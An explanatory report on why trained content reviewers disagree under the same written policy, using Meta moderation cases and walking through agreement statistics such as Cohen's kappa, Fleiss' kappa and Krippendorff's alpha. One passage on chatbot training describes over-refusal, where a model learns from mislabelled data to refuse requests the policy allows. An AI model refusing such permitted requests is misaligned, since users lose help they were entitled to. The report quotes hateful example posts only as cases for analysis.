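# Disagreement among trained reviewers applying the same written content policy

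## What it means for reviewers to disagree under one written policy

Online platforms write rules about what people may post, and AI developers write rules about what a model may help with. Both pay people to apply those rules to individual items. This work is called content moderation on platforms, and usually annotation when the verdicts are used to train software. In both settings, two trained people who have read the same rules often reach opposite verdicts on the same item. Meta acknowledges this about its platforms Facebook and Instagram in *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, which says that in theory two reviewers of the same post would always decide alike, but that judgments can vary where policies "are not sufficiently prescriptive". In *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020), researchers at Facebook,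 also attribute disagreement to subjectivity and to the mistakes people make when they are tired or under pressure.

In this report, a reviewer is anyone trained to judge items against a written policy, whether a platform moderator or a data annotator. The written policy includes all the definitions, examples and internal guidelines that reviewers must follow. The label is the verdict the reviewer records, such as "violates" or "does not violate".

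### From a post to a label

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, spent two years talking to six service providers, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. Its report, *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), gives a simplified account of what happens to a post. When a user uploads a post, software compares it with databases of known banned material and blocks any match. Everything else goes live, typically within seconds. On most services, a human reviewer sees the post only if a user or an outside organisation reports it or a classifier (software that estimates how likely an item is to break a rule) flags it. Reports and flags arrive faster than people can read them, so platforms rank the backlog. Meta's ranking factors include how likely the post is to break a rule, how fast it is spreading and how much harm it could do.

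Each reviewer at Meta works through a queue of posts. According to Meta's *Why Claims of Bias in Our Content Review Process Are Wrong* (2023), the company assigns posts at random so that reviewers cannot choose what they judge. Users cannot choose who reviews their posts either, so if two reviewers would decide differently, the outcome depends on which of them gets the post. Some posts need closer review. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a racial slur that one person uses as an attack and another uses about themselves. In such cases the company may supply background, and the reviewer can pass the post up to subject experts. Otherwise the reviewer decides and records a label, and the post stays up or comes down. Users can usually appeal a removal, which leads to another review.

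Reviewers may use fuller rules than the ones the public can read. Ofcom found that some providers write internal guidelines with extra definitions, exceptions and examples, and that these may remain unpublished, so an outsider who checks a decision against the public policy may be using the wrong text. Meta's *How review teams are trained* describes at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor, followed by practice on a replica of the review system and a report on where the trainee does and doesn't apply the policies consistently. When reviewers with this training disagree about a post, ignorance of the rules is not the obvious explanation.

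Meta describes weekly audits of all its review teams, each using a random sample of past decisions. To score a reviewer, an auditor needs a reference label, the verdict that counts as correct, which usually comes from a senior reviewer or a policy expert. Accuracy is how often the reviewer's label matches the reference label. Agreement is how often reviewers who judge the same item independently give the same label. Measuring agreement takes at least two reviewers per item, so a post that gets one reviewer and no audit provides no information about whether another reviewer would have decided differently.

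Software now does much of the reviewing as well as the flagging, but someone still has to decide what the right label is. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described Meta's plan to rely less on contractors and more on AI systems, including new tools built on large language models. Hutchinson (2026), citing the news outlet Axios, reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June and that this share was due to grow by the end of the year.

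### A complaint about refugees

Suppose a user reports a post that reads, in full, "Refugees come here to live off our taxes." Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, on the basis of characteristics such as race, religious affiliation or national origin. It protects refugees only against the most severe attacks, which Meta calls Tier 1. These include comparisons with animals or germs, allegations of serious immorality or criminality, and stereotypes historically linked to intimidation or violence. Insults about dishonesty or uselessness belong to Tier 2, which does not cover refugees as such. Meta also allows criticism of immigration policies.

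The reviewer must settle several questions about these eight words. The first is whether the complaint is about people or about a benefits system that the author finds too generous. If it is about people, the reviewer must decide whether living off other people's taxes amounts to serious immorality or whether the remark is an everyday insult that Meta permits against refugees. Meta introduces its examples of harmful stereotypes with "such as", so the reviewer must also judge whether the sponging refugee belongs among them despite not being listed. Meta also sometimes treats a word as a proxy for a protected group, depending on local nuance. If "refugees" is a common way of referring to one nationality or religion in this country, the Tier 2 ban on insults could apply after all.

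Under the most natural reading of the current text, the post probably stays up. Small changes to the post's wording make that less certain. "Refugees are leeches" compares people with an animal, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) gives the same word as an example of an insult that can incite hatred when the target is a group without much power. "Refugees leech off our taxes" uses the word as a verb, which English speakers also apply to flatmates and brothers-in-law, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it still compares people with an animal. A contested item is one on which competent reviewers disagree after reading the same policy.

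### Agreement, accuracy and objections to the rule

People who are unhappy with a decision on such a post may be objecting to any of three things, which they often confuse. The first is disagreement, which means that two reviewers gave the post different labels. The second is error, which means that a reviewer's label differed from the reference label. The third is the policy itself, and that objection is not about the reviewers.

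Objecting to a policy is different from finding that a reviewer misapplied it. In January 2025, Meta moved allegations of lesser crimes from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The Oversight Board, which hears final appeals against Meta's content decisions, notes in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) that Meta now allows the assertion that most migrants are thieves. Many people will find that rule objectionable, but a reviewer who agrees with them and removes such a post has made an error, even though the same removal would have been correct in December 2024.

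Agreement and accuracy come apart too. Take ten posts and two reviewers, each of whom departs from the reference label on two of the ten, so that each is 80% accurate. If they miss the same two posts, they agree on all ten, and on two of those they are both wrong. If they miss different posts, they differ on four and agree on six. The same accuracy is therefore compatible with agreement of 60% or of 100%, and a manager who looked only at agreement would take the pair with the shared mistakes for a perfect team. (Raw percentages have another fault, which is that two people who guess will often match by luck; chance-corrected statistics such as Cohen's kappa exist to deal with it.)

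Reviewers can agree with one another and still reach a result that the company later calls wrong. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted a reworked Pied Piper cartoon in which rats overrun the city of Knin until a piper leads them into a tractor, which disappears. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995 in an operation that drove out ethnic Serbs, some of whom fled on tractors. The cartoon never mentions Serbs by name. Users reported it 397 times. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision, Croatian-speaking reviewers decided about 40 times that there was no violation, and none of them passed it up to specialists. The Board inferred that reviewers had consistently looked for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta later declared all of those decisions wrong.

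In late January 2022, Meta's policy team decided that the cartoon broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not its letter. Later, while drafting its explanation for the Board, the company concluded that the cartoon broke the letter as well. Meta had changed its mind about whether the policy's wording covered attacks on a group that the author only hints at. The 40 decisions are therefore all correct under the letter of the policy as Meta read it in January and all errors under the later reading, although no reviewer changed a label. More reviewers would not have helped, since any method that treats the majority's verdict as the truth would have returned "does not violate" with great confidence. One case that the Board selected cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a reference label is itself somebody's reading of the policy.

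Members of a panel can disagree about whether a post violates a written policy. In a 2025 decision, the Oversight Board considered a German post that showed a woman holding up her hand, with text telling people to stop coming to Germany because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Tier 1 of Meta's policy forbids calling immigrants sexual predators, but only if the post targets more than half of the group. Under Meta's unpublished guidance, reviewers should leave a post up when that is unclear. Meta found it unclear whether the author meant all, most or some migrants, and left the post up. A majority of the Board ruled that the post violated the policy because they thought a statement without a qualifier such as "some" plainly generalised about immigrants. A minority saw no claim about all or most immigrants and found no violation.

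The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, so "violates" became the correct answer for that image. If the vote had gone the other way, the correct answer would have been the opposite, even though the image and the rule were the same. The majority also recommended that Meta reverse its presumption and treat an unqualified statement as an attack on the whole group. This recommendation is about what the policy should be, and so is the minority's objection that the change would require users to explain themselves.

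Measuring the accuracy of AI systems also requires a set of verdicts that someone has already declared right, and for posts like the Knin cartoon, the right verdict is in doubt. In November 2026 Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when they enforce against violating content. Employees told the newspaper that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both claims. Both may be true, because an average can improve while the hard cases get worse.

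### Asking for an opinion and asking for a verdict

Disagreement among reviewers would not be a defect if platforms wanted their opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of asking the question. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.) In descriptive annotation, a researcher asks people what they themselves think, for instance "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" In prescriptive annotation, the researcher gives them a rule and asks whether the post meets its criteria. Someone who finds the refugee post hateful but judges that Meta's policy permits it can consistently answer yes to the descriptive question and record "does not violate" under the prescriptive one.

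When annotators are asked for their personal views, as in descriptive work, disagreement is information about them, and there is no reason to train it away. Röttger and colleagues cite research across eight countries in which views on the harm of sexually explicit language varied strongly, while people everywhere regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. In prescriptive work, where annotators apply guidelines, they argue that disagreement calls for action because either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In their own experiment, annotators with a detailed rulebook agreed far more often than annotators who gave their personal views.

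When reviewers disagree, a policy team cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether rewriting the policy would remove it. Röttger and colleagues grant that no guidelines cover every possible item and that annotators have only their own judgment where there are gaps. Khurana and colleagues point to criminal law, where legislators try hard to define hate speech objectively but courts still struggle to apply the definitions predictably. They expect a clear definition to confine disagreement to borderline cases, though they have not measured this. If both groups are right, every policy is inadequate for some items.

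This report concerns disagreement in prescriptive annotation, where people are trained to apply a stated rule. Much published data on hate speech is a poor guide to this kind of disagreement. Khurana and colleagues surveyed the English datasets and concluded that most exist to train classifiers, and so need consistent labels, but many rely on definitions loose enough to let in personal opinion. Low agreement in such a dataset may only mean that the annotators had no proper rule to apply.

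### From labels to refusals

Similar labels also shape what an AI model will and will not do. A chatbot's developer writes a policy on which requests the model should help with. People, or AI judges (language models that decide whether an item or a response complies with a written policy), read requests with possible responses and mark each response as acceptable or not. The developer then adjusts the model to make responses like the acceptable ones more likely, often using a second model that has learned to predict the marks. The model learns to refuse requests through the same process. Suppose a user wants help with a letter to a newspaper complaining that refugees live off public money. If the human or AI judges marked helpful answers to such requests as violations and refusals as acceptable, the model learns to refuse. If the policy allows the request, that refusal is an over-refusal.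 Nguyen and colleagues warned that inaccurate human labels may make Facebook's enforcement models inaccurate, and a chatbot depends on its labels in the same way. Training rewards the model for matching the recorded mark, and a single mark does not show whether a second reviewer would have decided differently.

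## How to measure disagreement between reviewers

Comparing two reviewers' labels for the same posts takes only simple arithmetic. Misleading figures usually come from earlier mistakes in choosing the posts or in controlling what the second reviewer could see.

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts and each removes 100. They remove 60 of the same posts and keep 860 of the same posts. They disagree on the other 80, with each removing 40 that the other keeps. They therefore agree on 920 of the 1,000 posts, or 92%.

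### Draw the sample at random

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) requires a random or nearly random sample of the material whose reliability is in question. Appeals give platforms a large stock of posts with two verdicts, but not a random sample, because users appeal removals. If users appealed all 100 of the first reviewer's removals, the second reviewer would uphold 60 and reverse 40. Agreement on the appeals would be 60%, although the two reviewers agree on 92% of the whole batch. Real appeals may show even lower agreement, since users who think they have a good case are presumably more likely to appeal.

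Flagged posts distort the figure in the same direction. Users and classifiers flag posts that look as if they might break a rule, so a flagged sample leaves out posts that all reviewers would agree on, such as birthday photographs. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) collected 13,766 German tweets by searching for hashtags that people can use offensively, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome, and filtered them down to 541. Six of the researchers then judged the tweets, with two judging each one, and their agreement was low (0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The same six people would surely have disagreed less often about tweets in general.

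A random sample of flagged posts from the review queue is suitable for studying disagreement in reviewers' daily work, but it doesn't support claims about everything on the platform.

Sampling from all posts is difficult because violations are rare. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that hate speech makes up about 1% of online speech. At that rate, 1,000 random posts would contain about ten hateful ones, too few to show how two reviewers handle hate speech. The usual remedy is to sample heavily from the posts that a classifier scores as risky and lightly from the rest, then weight each group by its true share of all posts before computing any statistics.

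### Hide the first verdict

The second reviewer must not know what the first one decided. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, asks that people work from identical written instructions without discussing the task with each other. Letting them discuss the instructions, or settle doubts by consensus, produces deceptively high agreement. For example, suppose two reviewers working independently would disagree on 80 of 1,000 posts. If the second reviewer sees the first one's labels and adopts them on half of those 80, agreement rises from 92% to 96%, although neither reviewer interprets the policy any differently.

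Test posts should arrive mixed in with ordinary work, because a reviewer who receives a post in an appeals queue can work out that a colleague removed it, even if the label is hidden. Both reviewers also need the same background information and the same version of the policy. If one judged a post in December 2024 and the other in February 2025, they might disagree because Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025.

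Where reviewers can escalate a post to specialists, one reviewer may remove a post that the other escalates. An analyst may then treat the escalation as a missing label and drop the pair. This discards the posts that reviewers found hardest, which raises measured agreement. It is safer to count "escalate" as a separate label.

### Show reviewers some posts twice

Some of the disagreement between two reviewers arises because each of them judges the same content differently at different times. Krippendorff calls a person's consistency over time "stability", and notes that a comparison between people captures both this inconsistency and the differences between them. To separate the two, a platform can give each reviewer some of the same posts again, without labelling them as repeats, after enough time has passed for the reviewer to forget their first answers.

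The two reviewers above disagreed on 8% of posts. If each also reverses their own verdict on 8% of repeated posts, inconsistency alone can explain the disagreement, because they differ from each other no more often than from themselves. If each reverses only 1%, most of the 8% reflects a lasting difference in how they judge. People do contradict themselves on repeated items, so a team that doesn't repeat posts may rewrite a policy to fix disagreements that were really slips.

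### Compute agreement

Percentage agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of items that reviewers label the same way. Chance matches inflate it, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case in which 95% of items fall in one category and 5% in the other. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

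Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two reviewers labelled posts independently, each at their usual rate. The numerator is the amount by which their agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest that amount could be. In the example, each reviewer removes 10% of posts. By chance they would both remove 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and both keep 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so $p_e$ is 82%. Kappa is therefore 0.10 divided by 0.18, or about 0.56.

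Now suppose that half of all posts break the rules, that each reviewer removes 500, and that they still split on 80.

| | Each reviewer removes 100 | Each reviewer removes 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 60 | 460 |
| Both keep | 860 | 460 |
| Split | 80 | 80 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| If one removes a post, how often the other does too | 60% | 92% |

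Kappa changes a lot even though the number of splits stays the same, which writers on statistics often call a paradox. The last row makes it less puzzling. When violations are rare, 80 splits are a lot compared with the number of removals, and if one reviewer removed a post, there was a 40% chance that the other would have left it up. When half of all posts violate the policy, that chance is 8%.

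Mistakes in sampling and blinding distort kappa even more than the percentage of agreement. In the sample of 100 appealed posts, the first reviewer's label is always "remove", so chance agreement is 60%, the same as observed agreement, and kappa is zero. Kappa would be zero for any number of upheld removals except 100, when it is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. When the second reviewer sees the first label and defers to it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.78.

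Some statisticians think kappa is too low when one label dominates. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa's correction for chance assumes reviewers always guess. Two experts may give nearly everything the same label because nearly everything deserves it, but kappa counts most of that agreement as chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, describes two alternatives. Bennett's S assumes that chance would produce every label equally often, and Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is more stable when one label dominates. On the 1,000 posts, S is 0.84 and AC1 is about 0.90.

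The complaint is fair, since reviewers don't decide at random whether to remove something as plainly harmless as a birthday photograph. But it is a less persuasive reason to prefer the higher numbers in content moderation. S and AC1 are high here mainly because the reviewers agree about posts that neither wanted to remove, while users and policy teams mostly want to know about posts that at least one reviewer wanted to remove.

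### More than two reviewers

Cohen's kappa applies when the same two people label every item. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, says that using it in another design gives an invalid estimate "without warning". Cohen's kappa would be unsuitable for a sample of Meta's ordinary reviews because Meta assigns posts to reviewers at random, so the pair would change from post to post.

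Fleiss' kappa allows different people to judge different posts, provided that every post gets the same number of labels, $n$. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of reviewers who gave post $i$ the label $j$, the agreement on that post is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

which is the share of reviewer pairs that match. Three reviewers make three pairs, and if two of them remove the post and one keeps it, only one pair matches and $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all posts takes the place of $p_o$ in Cohen's formula. For chance agreement, the analyst pools everyone's labels, works out the share that went to each label, and adds up the squares of those shares.

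The pooling matters when one reviewer is stricter than another. Suppose the first reviewer removes 140 posts and the second removes 60 of the same 140. They still split on 80, but now every split goes the same way. Cohen's kappa rises slightly, from 0.556 to 0.563, because the formula takes each person's own removal rate as given, while Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.556. Hayes and Krippendorff object to Cohen's kappa on these grounds, since a systematic difference between two people ought not to improve their score. In this example the difference is trivial, though it does go the wrong way. (The shared name is an accident. As Artstein and Poesio explain, Fleiss generalised an older measure called Scott's pi, which also pools the labels.)

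Krippendorff's alpha copes with the untidiest data. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The top of the fraction, $D_o$, measures how much reviewers' labels for the same post actually differ. The bottom, $D_e$, measures how much they would differ if the labels had nothing to do with the posts. For two reviewers and a yes-or-no label, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to

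$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\frac{o_{01}}{n_0 n_1}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of labels, $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of noes and yeses, and $o_{01}$ is the number of items on which the two people split. In Krippendorff's example, Meg and Owen judge ten items, giving 14 noes and 6 yeses, and split on four items. They agree on 60% of the items, but alpha is only 0.095. For the 1,000 posts, the same formula gives 1 − 1,999 × 80 / (1,800 × 200), which is again 0.56. With two reviewers and a large sample, alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa, which is close enough here but not in general.

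Alpha works when some posts have two labels and others have five. The calculation uses every pair of labels on the same post and ignores posts with only one label. It can also account for the order of labels such as "no violation", "Tier 2" and "Tier 1", so that labels one step apart count as a smaller disagreement than labels two steps apart. This can change alpha a good deal. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate newspaper articles on a four-step scale of how competitive a political candidate seemed. Alpha was 0.48 when every mismatch counted equally and 0.76 when smaller mismatches counted for less. Reports of alpha for severity ratings should therefore state how mismatches were weighted.

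### Lopsided labels in HateModerate

The effect of lopsided labels also appears in real data. Zheng and colleagues collected examples for each of the 41 guidelines in Facebook's hate speech policy as it stood in November 2022. Computer science students searched existing datasets for hateful posts that matched a given guideline, and wrote or generated more where they found too few. Sixteen other students then checked whether each example matched. Their raw agreement was 89.64% and alpha was 0.52. For a second set, of non-hateful examples that resembled the hateful ones, four students checked whether each example was related to its guideline. Their raw agreement was similar, at 91.15%, but alpha was 0.81.

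The likely reason is that an earlier student had already picked out the hateful examples as matches, so "match" was nearly always the answer. If the percentages and alphas describe the same pooled pairs of labels, they imply that the most common label made up about 88% of labels in the hateful set and about 64% in the non-hateful set. Chance alone would then produce 78% agreement in the first set and 54% in the second.

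On a platform the most common label is "keep" rather than "match", but the formulas work the same way in both cases. The figures do not apply to platform reviewers, because the students only had to judge whether an example fitted one given guideline, which is easier than deciding which of 41 guidelines, if any, a post breaks.

Cohen's kappa can be low even when two reviewers agree on most cases, if nearly all their agreements are on the same answer. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Because 52 of those 53 agreements were the same answer, kappa was 0.18. Dividing the 53 agreements evenly between the two answers raised it to 0.77.

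### Why one number is not enough

Two reviewers can have a raw agreement of 92% without ever agreeing on a removal. If each removes 40 of 1,000 posts and the two sets don't overlap, they still agree to keep the other 920, and kappa is slightly below zero.

Kappa on its own is ambiguous too. A value of 0.56 describes the reviewers who split on 80 posts in 1,000, and also two reviewers who each remove half of all posts and split on 222. The difference matters to a manager because the second pair gives nearly three times as many users a verdict that depended on who reviewed the post. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa because one label often dominates in safety evaluation, which can make alpha and kappa look poor even when judges usually agree.

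The best figures to publish are the four counts behind the statistics: how many posts both reviewers removed, how many both kept, how many only the first removed, and how many only the second removed. Readers can calculate any of the measures from these counts, including the 60% in the table, which they couldn't get from raw agreement or kappa alone.

### What counts as good agreement

Krippendorff's customary thresholds are an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable data and at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Ross and colleagues found that their own hate speech labels fell far short of these thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more lenient, calling a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong.

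Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the widely used 0.80 threshold for reliability to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the practice of sorting texts into categories to study them. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability fell below 0.8. This matters to a researcher testing whether hostile headlines go with falling circulation, but it has no obvious bearing on how many wrongful removals a platform should tolerate.

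A kappa above 0.8 does not guarantee good training data. Reidsma and Carletta simulated labels with known correct answers, added errors, and trained a neural network on the result. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at low values of kappa. When the simulated reviewer overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its scores on test data containing the same errors were too high. This could happen even with kappa above 0.8 if the real pattern in the data was weak.

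A platform that wants a threshold would do better to base it on how much harm its mistakes do. For example, it could set a limit on how often a removed post would have stayed up if a different reviewer had judged it. The actual rate in the worked example is 40%, which is hard to defend for a rule that can lead to someone losing their account, but perhaps tolerable for one that only hides a post behind a warning.

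### Attach a confidence interval

A different sample of 1,000 posts would have given a slightly different kappa. The simplest way to estimate how much kappa varies between samples is the bootstrap. A computer draws 1,000 posts at random from the original 1,000, replacing each after it is drawn, so some posts appear more than once and others not at all. It computes kappa for that sample and repeats the process, say, 10,000 times. Hayes and Krippendorff found little benefit in more repetitions than that. The middle 95% of the resulting kappas form the 95% confidence interval.

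For the 1,000 posts, the interval around the kappa of 0.56 runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.64. The interval for raw agreement is much narrower, from about 90% to 94%. Kappa is less certain because it depends heavily on the few posts that any reviewer removed. With only 100 posts, its interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8, which is so wide that the result would be nearly useless.

The same method estimates how likely it is that a team's true agreement is below a target. In the newspaper study, alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff put the probability that the true value was below 0.80 at about 95%, and below 0.70 at about 1%. They dismiss the more familiar test of whether agreement is better than chance, because trustworthy data require nearly perfect agreement, and agreement can be better than chance while falling far short of that.

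This kind of interval accounts for chance in which posts were sampled but not in which reviewers were chosen, and a different pair might agree much more or much less. A platform with thousands of reviewers therefore learns more from many pairs who each judge a few posts than from one pair who judge a thousand.

### Report each policy area separately

A single agreement figure for all policies can be badly wrong, even if that figure is kappa. Suppose there are two queues of 500 posts. Reviewers usually remove 90% of posts in the first, which is full of obvious spam, and 10% in the second. If two reviewers stop reading and remove posts at random at each queue's usual rate, kappa is zero within each queue. Across both queues together, they agree on 82% of posts while each removes half of them, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. That is higher than the kappa for the careful pair in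 the worked example, although these two reviewers knew only which queue each post was in.

Separate figures for each policy area correct this false impression and show where agreement is low. *Measuring agreement among several raters* similarly recommends computing kappa for each label category as well as overall. It is also worth separating the figures by language, since different people review Croatian and English posts.

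Groups of reviewers within one policy area are harder to compare. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) show in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that when two groups disagree in opposite directions on different comments, pooling the comments can hide the difference between the groups. They found that up to 20 annotators per comment are enough to detect such differences reliably, but few datasets have that many, and two reviewers per post are too few.

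Dividing the sample leaves fewer posts in each part and widens the confidence intervals. Spreading 1,000 posts over ten policy areas leaves only about 100 in each, so a team that wants a usable figure for harassment in Croatian has to plan for it when drawing the sample.

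## What platform audits and records show

The most useful evidence of disagreement among working reviewers would come from having a second reviewer judge randomly chosen posts without seeing the first verdict. Journalists, regulators and platforms have mostly published other evidence, such as scores against a reference label, reversals after a complaint, and similar posts that got different verdicts. These reflect disagreement, but they also depend on who chose the posts and whose decision was final.

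### Tests by journalists

In 2016 NPR, the American public broadcaster, flagged nearly 200 Facebook posts that might count as hate speech against black or white people in the United States. Facebook changed its position on dozens, removing some and restoring others. In one case, days after a police officer killed Philando Castile in Minnesota, a user urged people to start "sniping" officers. Reviewers left the comment up, and a Facebook spokesperson later called that a mistake.

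Facebook reversed its decisions in two situations. Sometimes NPR flagged a post again through the ordinary system and got a different answer, which is close to a second review, although the second reviewer may have known the first decision. Other times NPR took the post to headquarters and staff there overruled the reviewer, which compares the reviewer's decision with a reference label. NPR didn't count the two kinds of reversal separately or give a number more exact than "dozens", so its test yields no error rate. It also chose the posts itself, from the kind of material on which reviewers are most likely to disagree.

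Current and former employees told NPR that contractors judged a flagged post about every ten seconds. Facebook said the numbers were wrong but offered no others. Reviewers also often couldn't see the conversation around a post. One source gave the example "Becky looks pregnant", which could be bullying or a compliment, and said that the reviewer "pretty much tosses a coin". Rewording the policy would not settle that case, because the reviewer would still be missing the context.

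ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, ran a larger test in 2017. It collected more than 900 posts from readers and found that reviewers often reached different verdicts on similar content. Reviewers left up an image declaring that the only good Muslim was a dead one but removed a single line reading "Death to the Muslims" after repeated reports, even though both broke Facebook's rules.

ProPublica asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 of these items. Facebook admitted that its reviewers had made mistakes on 22 and defended its rulings on 19. Six more items broke the rules, but no reviewer had judged them because users had flagged them incorrectly or the author had deleted them. Facebook said it had too little information about the last two. In the company's public reply, *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*, Osofsky put the number of violations at 28, which matches the total of the 22 mistakes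 and the six unreviewed items.

Reviewers had therefore erred on 22 of the 41 items that they had judged and that Facebook could assess, or 54%. The general error rate can't be estimated from this sample, because readers submitted items they believed Facebook had got wrong and ProPublica then chose 49 of them. The 19 decisions that Facebook defended are in some ways more informative, since it stood by nearly half of the decisions it could assess even in a collection of suspected mistakes.

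Some Facebook users had concluded that the outcome of a report depended on which reviewer handled it. A group called Double Standards flagged the same posts together, hoping to reach a sympathetic reviewer. If one reviewer in five would remove a post, ten independent reviews have an 89% chance of producing at least one removal. Facebook told ProPublica that it recognised duplicate reports and capped the number of reviews per post. Even so, a removal after many reports is weak evidence of what most reviewers would decide.

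### How Facebook scored its reviewers

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that the company's review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. This figure measures reviewers' decisions against a reference label. It is unusual among the company's public figures because it covers only human reviewers.

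The following spring a panel of academics, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, reported on Facebook's metrics. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), the group found the accuracy audit well designed, "if executed as described". Princeton's school of public affairs said that Facebook had paid the members a fixed fee in advance, so their pay did not depend on their conclusions (Princeton SPIA, 2019). The finding supports the audit's design but doesn't establish how accurate the reviewers were.

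*CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Facebook used to score reviewers without reference labels. It uses posts that several people have labelled, along with any classifier scores, to estimate several unknowns together. These include how common violations are, the most likely true label of each post, and each reviewer's confusion matrix, a table of how often that person labels violating and harmless posts correctly.

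Suppose that 10% of posts in a queue break the rules, and that every reviewer removes 90% of those posts and 5% of the harmless ones. If one reviewer removes a post, the probability that it breaks the rules is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 67\%$$

One reviewer's decision to remove the post leaves too much uncertainty to act on, so the system requests another review. If the second reviewer also removes the post, the probability that it should be removed rises to 97%, but if the second reviewer keeps it, the probability falls to 17%. If the first reviewer had kept the post, the probability would have been about 1%, and a second review would have been unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues found that requesting extra reviews only when confidence was low required up to 20% fewer reviews than a majority vote.

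The 97% in this example depends on the two reviewers making mistakes independently. Nguyen and colleagues observed that people's mistakes often correlate with the difficulty of the item, and were working on a version that allowed for this. On the Knin cartoon, a system that assumes independence would have assigned a probability of almost 100% to the verdict that Meta later rejected. Without an outside reference label, a confusion matrix measures how much a reviewer deviates from colleagues, which may be quite different from how much they deviate from the policy on contested items.

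### Meta's precision figures

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By August, Meta claimed in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. It then began publishing a global measure called precision, the share of removals that were correct. The first figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

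Zuckerberg's one in ten referred to human review teams, while precision also covers removals by software, so comparing it with these figures doesn't show whether reviewers have improved since 2018. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that software made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary user content in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and that nearly half of all these removals were for spam. Global precision probably reflects the performance of the spam filters more than anyone's reading of the hate speech policy.

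According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company measures precision by sampling content it has acted on, having people label it again under the policy, and calculating the share that broke the rules. The calculation excludes posts that stayed up, so a reviewer who removed only the most blatant violations and missed everything else would have high precision.

The sample's labellers also make mistakes, which can lower measured precision. Suppose 95% of removals are correct and the labellers get 5% of items wrong in either direction. They will rightly confirm 90.25% of the sample and wrongly confirm another 0.25%, so measured precision will be 90.5%. Meta says labelling errors typically don't affect the measurement. As a safeguard, it may have two people label an item and a third break any tie.

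A tiebreaking reviewer is much better at correcting careless mistakes than at resolving items on which qualified reviewers disagree. If two-thirds of qualified reviewers would call a post a violation, a majority of three reviewers drawn at random will still find no violation 26% of the time.

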